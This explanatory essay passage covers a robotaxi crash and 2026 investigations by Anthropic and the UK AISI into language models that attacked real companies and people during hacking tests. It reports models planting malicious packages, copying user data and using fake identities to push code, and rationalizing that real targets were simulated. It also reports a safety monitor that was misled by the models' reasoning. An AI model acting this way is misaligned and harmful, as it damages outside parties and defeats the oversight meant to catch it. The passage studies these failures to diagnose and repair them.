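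The car didn't correct its mistake when it received further evidence. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. One wheel spun as her body resisted the car's movement, and the car finally stopped because it treated the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

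Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car's design was at fault as well as its estimate. After hitting something it was supposed to treat as a possible person, the car moved without waiting for human advice. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman thinks a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it.

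The pull-over was meant to minimize safety risks and "other disruption" after a collision, according to Cruise's later recall notice, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. Stationary robotaxis had blocked traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have influenced the design. But a short wait does little harm. If driving off with someone underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until remote staff can look, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 0.1%. The car could have followed this rule without locating the pedestrian, as long as it accounted for the chance that it was wrong.

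The robotaxi also made errors before the impact. It had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but its software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it sent the brake command about half a second later. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

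Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. NHTSA records the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed still, which could happen after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise said it had developed a fix and installed it on its supervised test cars. NHTSA describes the defect by what the car did, and either a better estimate of where the impact occurred or a more cautious rule about moving could fix it. If the car misjudged another collision, only the more cautious rule would still protect a person underneath.

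### How far the records reach

The recorded data from both crashes show which estimate led to which action, so they are stronger evidence than behaviour alone. The data show that the robotaxi had misjudged where the woman was, whereas someone who only watched it drive off might have thought that it valued clear roads above her life.

Accident reports can't show how often such errors occur, because investigators see mainly the ones that do harm. Uber's software may have lost track of many pedestrians who were never in danger. The companies' own figures don't measure mistaken predictions either, because they cover only visible events. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Cruise's lawyers wrote that the San Francisco crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in over five million miles.

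The reports also cannot establish how the cars would have behaved with different beliefs. The simulations of the Tempe crash came from Uber and Volvo, which both had an interest in the result. Exponent worked from data supplied by Cruise, and the published version of its review is heavily redacted. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the law firm that wrote the accompanying report on Cruise's dealings with regulators worked for both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator left out the dragging.

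Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite the San Francisco crash as an example of model exploitation, but the published evidence doesn't support this. The robotaxi chose from a short list of responses based on how it had classified the collision, rather than searching through many plans and settling on one that looked good because of an error. The Tempe car's planner did work out a path around the woman, but the mistake about her movement came from the programs that classified and tracked her. In both crashes, the car acted on an error it had already made about its surroundings, much like the power-grid agent that overloaded a transmission line.

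## Incident investigations: language models that attacked real systems they called simulated

In 2026, several language models attacked real companies and people during tests of their hacking ability, often while stating that the targets were simulated. Investigators then replayed the models' runs. A run is a text containing instructions, reasoning, actions and results, so investigators could restart it at any point, change a line and see what the model did next.

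### How the tests reached real targets

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into the computers of a made-up organization and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. Developers use these exercises to learn how much harm a hacker could do with a model, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes the cases. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between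 Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful package in a public software registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
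- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It looked for the flag elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped after recognizing that the company was real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four separate runs and copied user data.

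### Two diagnoses in six weeks

In its July account, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. The models had done what the exercise asked, but in most cases they wrongly believed that the systems they reached were part of it. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that realistic details are weak evidence that a target is real, because designers of such exercises often include them.

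The main evidence for this diagnosis was the models' reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Some facts in the same account fitted the diagnosis poorly. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was in a real system and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

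On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. The new assessment found two faults, *biased reasoning* (Anthropic's term for what is essentially motivated reasoning) and *recklessness* (a readiness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm).

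Recklessness is a value error. Biased reasoning is harder to classify, because the model's goals lead it to a false belief. If the July diagnosis had been right, accurate information alone would have stopped the attacks. Anthropic tested this by replaying the runs with altered information.

### Telling Mythos 5 that the internet was real

In one experiment, the researchers restarted Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the results it had received to look more like the real internet or more like a simulation, then let the model continue for five turns.

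| Evidence added | Model said the target might be real | Model took out-of-bounds actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |
| Signs of the real internet | 88% | about 45% |

A result like this would identify the reckless robot at the bridge, but Mythos 5 may not have believed the added evidence. In one continuation, it wrote that it was looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". The researchers also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they might in 17% of replays with signs of the real internet and 10% of replays without added evidence, and the margins of error overlap. The signs made the model mention the possibility far more often, but they may hardly have changed how likely it thought this was.

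A stronger statement did change the model's behaviour. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

A threshold could explain both results. Suppose an attack brings a benefit G if the target belongs to the exercise and does harm H if the target is real, and let p be the probability that it is real. Attacking is worthwhile only if

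(1 − p)G > pH, or p < G/(G + H)

An agent that gives almost no weight to harm will stop only when it is nearly certain that the target is real. Mythos 5 behaved much like this. It gave some weight to whether its victims were real, but it had to be far more certain that they were than a careful person would before stopping. On this account, it had a value error as well as a false belief.

In some replays, Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without the reminder. Neither a stable belief nor a stable value explains these results. The reminder was still there to read, but the model's own recent actions seemed to outweigh it.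 Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

### A model that stopped, and one that knew

Of the models in the July account, the research model seemed to behave best. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica, but it stopped on its own when it recognized a real company. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

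To check, the researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition and counted how often the model called off the attack within ten turns. In some replays they changed the details the model saw, and in others they wrote the opening of its reasoning, a technique called *prefilling*.

| Change to the run | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fictional | 0% |
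| Reasoning starts with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning starts by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning starts by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The last two rows resemble the misinformed robot. The model always stopped once its reasoning contained the right belief, so its goals apparently ruled out attacking a company it took to be real. But the researchers had supplied that belief. When the model had the same evidence but had to reach its own conclusion, it continued in more than nine replays out of ten. The neutral statement also had some effect, which suggests that part of any prefill's influence comes from interrupting the model.

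The original decision to stop may therefore have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten turns, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 turns. If it kept going for the same reason each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

In another set of replays, new instructions let the research model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but the command for abandoning the task didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and at one point broke into an outside organization's machine. A working way to quit might have prevented both attacks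 without changing what either model believed about the internet.

Opus 4.7 had a different belief error. In replays of its run, it correctly answered that the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to enter the company's system. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, since the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. The researchers tested the two beliefs separately:

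| Information added | Any contact with the real system | Attempts to alter data, get past a login or scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behavior, because the model already believed it, but evidence about permission had a large effect. This supports the explanation that the model mistakenly believed it was authorized. However, a notice forbidding access is also an order, so the model may have obeyed it without changing its mind about whether it had been authorized before. The shutdown experiments had the same ambiguity.

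Opus 4.7 also questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission, it answered every time that its actions weren't permitted. When they asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of about 25% that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. With p = 0.25, the formula makes an attack worthwhile only if the harm to an innocent company counts for less than three times the benefit of reaching the flag. If those answers reflect what the model believed during the attack, it was reckless even given its own beliefs.

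### Evidence of motivated reasoning

Howe and Carroll deliberately trained a small model to use motivated reasoning, but Anthropic found signs of it in much larger models that nobody had trained to reason this way. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the incident, without the rest of the run, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the run, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% and did not address the question after the other 27%.

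The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the copies were answering a question and the original model commented only when it chose to. But even excluding the actions it didn't comment on, the original model called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. The gap was smaller for the research model. Separate copies judged that 66% of the evidence it had gathered about the internet pointed to a real system, while the model itself had judged 31% that way in its original reasoning.

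A more serious objection is that the copies hadn't seen the prompt, which told the original model that everything was simulated. An agent with good reason to believe this can fairly treat a realistic website as part of the simulation. But this excuse weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose the model began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result was only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After 100 independent results, the odds would be about 14 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 took over 1,800 actions. Its results weren't independent, but its stated view should at least have shifted towards the internet being real.

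The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose again to about 40% after software had condensed the earlier part of the run into a summary. A belief that followed the evidence would be unlikely to change in this way.

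When the model conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic's researchers also asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it first gave a 5% probability that its target was real. By the formula, continuing at 5% makes sense only if the harm counts for less than 19 times the benefit. The researchers pointed out that it was proceeding anyway, which gave it an incentive to lower its estimate but no new evidence. It then called the 5% figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2% at most.

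Two further tests gave weaker results. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after dangerous actions (13%) than after harmless ones (17%). Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

The research model's replies were more candid. When a researcher described how the model had treated the two kinds of evidence differently and asked whether this was biased, every reply at least partly agreed, and 28% reversed the model's earlier position, concluding that the internet was real. This is encouraging, but the question was leading, and language models often agree with whoever is asking.

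### What the models' internal activity added

The researchers then looked for beliefs that the models had not put into words. One tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, translates a model's internal activity into a written description. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool described the environment as real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested that it was. A second tool measures how closely the model's activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. It found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable sentences.

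The first tool also described some of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions as rationalizations, using phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". It did this consistently for 103 of the 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing in these answers, so the description may only summarize the text. The tool can also produce false descriptions. And a model could register that a web page looks genuine while still believing that somebody had built it for the exercise.

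Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. For the research model, the tools detected signs of rationalization at one point in the original run, after the model had established that its internet access was real. They detected no other sign that it was hiding doubts. Neither tool can read or overwrite a stored probability the way an engineer could with the misinformed robot.

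### The UK investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had a separate incident in the same month while running capture-the-flag exercises in which it had deliberately given models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs.

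In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise by legitimate means, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI wrote in August that it couldn't be certain when the model understood that its actions were real.

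*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's attempt to find out. Long runs contain more text than a model can take in, so software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 edits, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the internet was real. Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

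After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's experiment with added signs of realism, because here the model's answers about harm changed decisively and its actions didn't. The simplest reading is that Mythos 5 knew it would hurt someone and didn't care enough to stop, but a belief intervention supports that reading only if the belief we changed is the one that guides the agent's choices. The robot at the bridge would use a single estimate of the chance that the bridge holds, both to answer a question and to choose a route. A language model may answer correctly when asked about harm, yet never consider harm while working. Across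 the models tested, the reasoning mentioned real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training for good behaviour may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

They also studied the arguments models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was the circular argument that a real exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so this outsider must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so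 a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

The one-sidedness is only limited evidence of a motive, because the maintainer really was a person, and even a model without a motive would tend to need bad arguments mainly for the wrong answer. Anthropic suggests that such errors could occur without a motive because models train largely in simulated environments and may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A better test would use a task that the model could complete only if its surroundings were real. If the model then used bad arguments to conclude that they were real, the motive would be clear.

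Other results do point to a motive. As an attack went on, Mythos 5 stated increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid arguments. The researchers used another model to judge whether the results of Mythos 5's actions in 25 such runs linked the maintainer to the exercise. It judged that the results were evidence against a link in 18 runs and evidence for a link in only one. Mythos 5's stated belief had again moved against the evidence and towards justifying what it was already doing.

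### Other models, and tests they recognize

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Claude Opus 5, often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, clearly acted against their own answers.

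AISI then built 100 simulated exercises in which a model could attack someone outside the task. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, along with the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't complete such an attack:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
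| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

A model's reasons for attacking or holding back matter for predicting what it will do elsewhere. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to fail, so it might act differently if an attack were easier.

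Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also far more likely to raise the possibility in their reasoning that the exercise was a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. A model that suspects such a test may behave well for that reason alone, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

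Recognizing a simulation can instead make a model behave worse, since it may think nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack systems on the real internet, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

Anthropic met the same difficulty when it recreated the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every one of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model reasoned that something was fake. In about three quarters of them it thought the whole environment was fake, and in the rest only the people, whom it took for bots or actors. Because the model was right this time, Anthropic can't tell from these runs whether it attacked because it correctly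 saw that no one would be harmed, or whether it would find a reason to think so in any environment.

### How much weight to give a simulated attack

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Their main reason is that models in the incidents said the same thing about real targets. They also cite OpenAI's finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. If a model can't reliably tell a simulation from reality, its good conduct towards targets it believes are real offers little protection.

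A simulated attack is evidence about a model's beliefs and values combined, and doesn't show how much each contributed. An attack on a made-up company harms nobody, and playing along with an exercise isn't a defect in a model that would stop if the target were real. The research model stopped 100% of the time after the prefill, which shows that a model can attack targets it calls simulated and still respect targets it accepts as real.

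The replays also have limitations. Most began in the middle of an attack, with the model's earlier harmful actions already in the record, and the momentum effect suggests that this alone makes further harm more likely. In some of Anthropic's comparisons, a model continued a run that a different model had begun. The recreated incidents used an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates of bad behaviour are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, so findings such as the rise from 11% to 88% deserve more trust than the claim that Mythos 5 misbehaves 82% of the time.

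Both organizations were also investigating failures in tests they had run themselves. Anthropic's July diagnosis was the more comfortable one for a company that sells the models, and Anthropic deserves some credit for abandoning it. Both have arranged for METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, to examine the incidents.

### From diagnosis to repair

Secure test environments would have prevented these incidents whatever the models believed or wanted. Fixing the models requires some idea of where their biased reasoning came from, and Anthropic found no single cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying it was in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which a design fault had made impossible to solve as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours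 reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. But these excuses became rarer during Mythos 5's training, and milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded either.

The most promising fix so far changes what training rewards. Anthropic had built some training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the partly trained model averaged about 5.2 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1. A version trained from the same starting point with a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8. The tasks were aimed at the model's values and taught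 it that giving up can be the right outcome, but they also improved how it formed beliefs, and it made fewer excuses for continuing.

Biased reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour, as it had in Howe and Carroll's experiments. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. The monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it noticed, and it flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and results.
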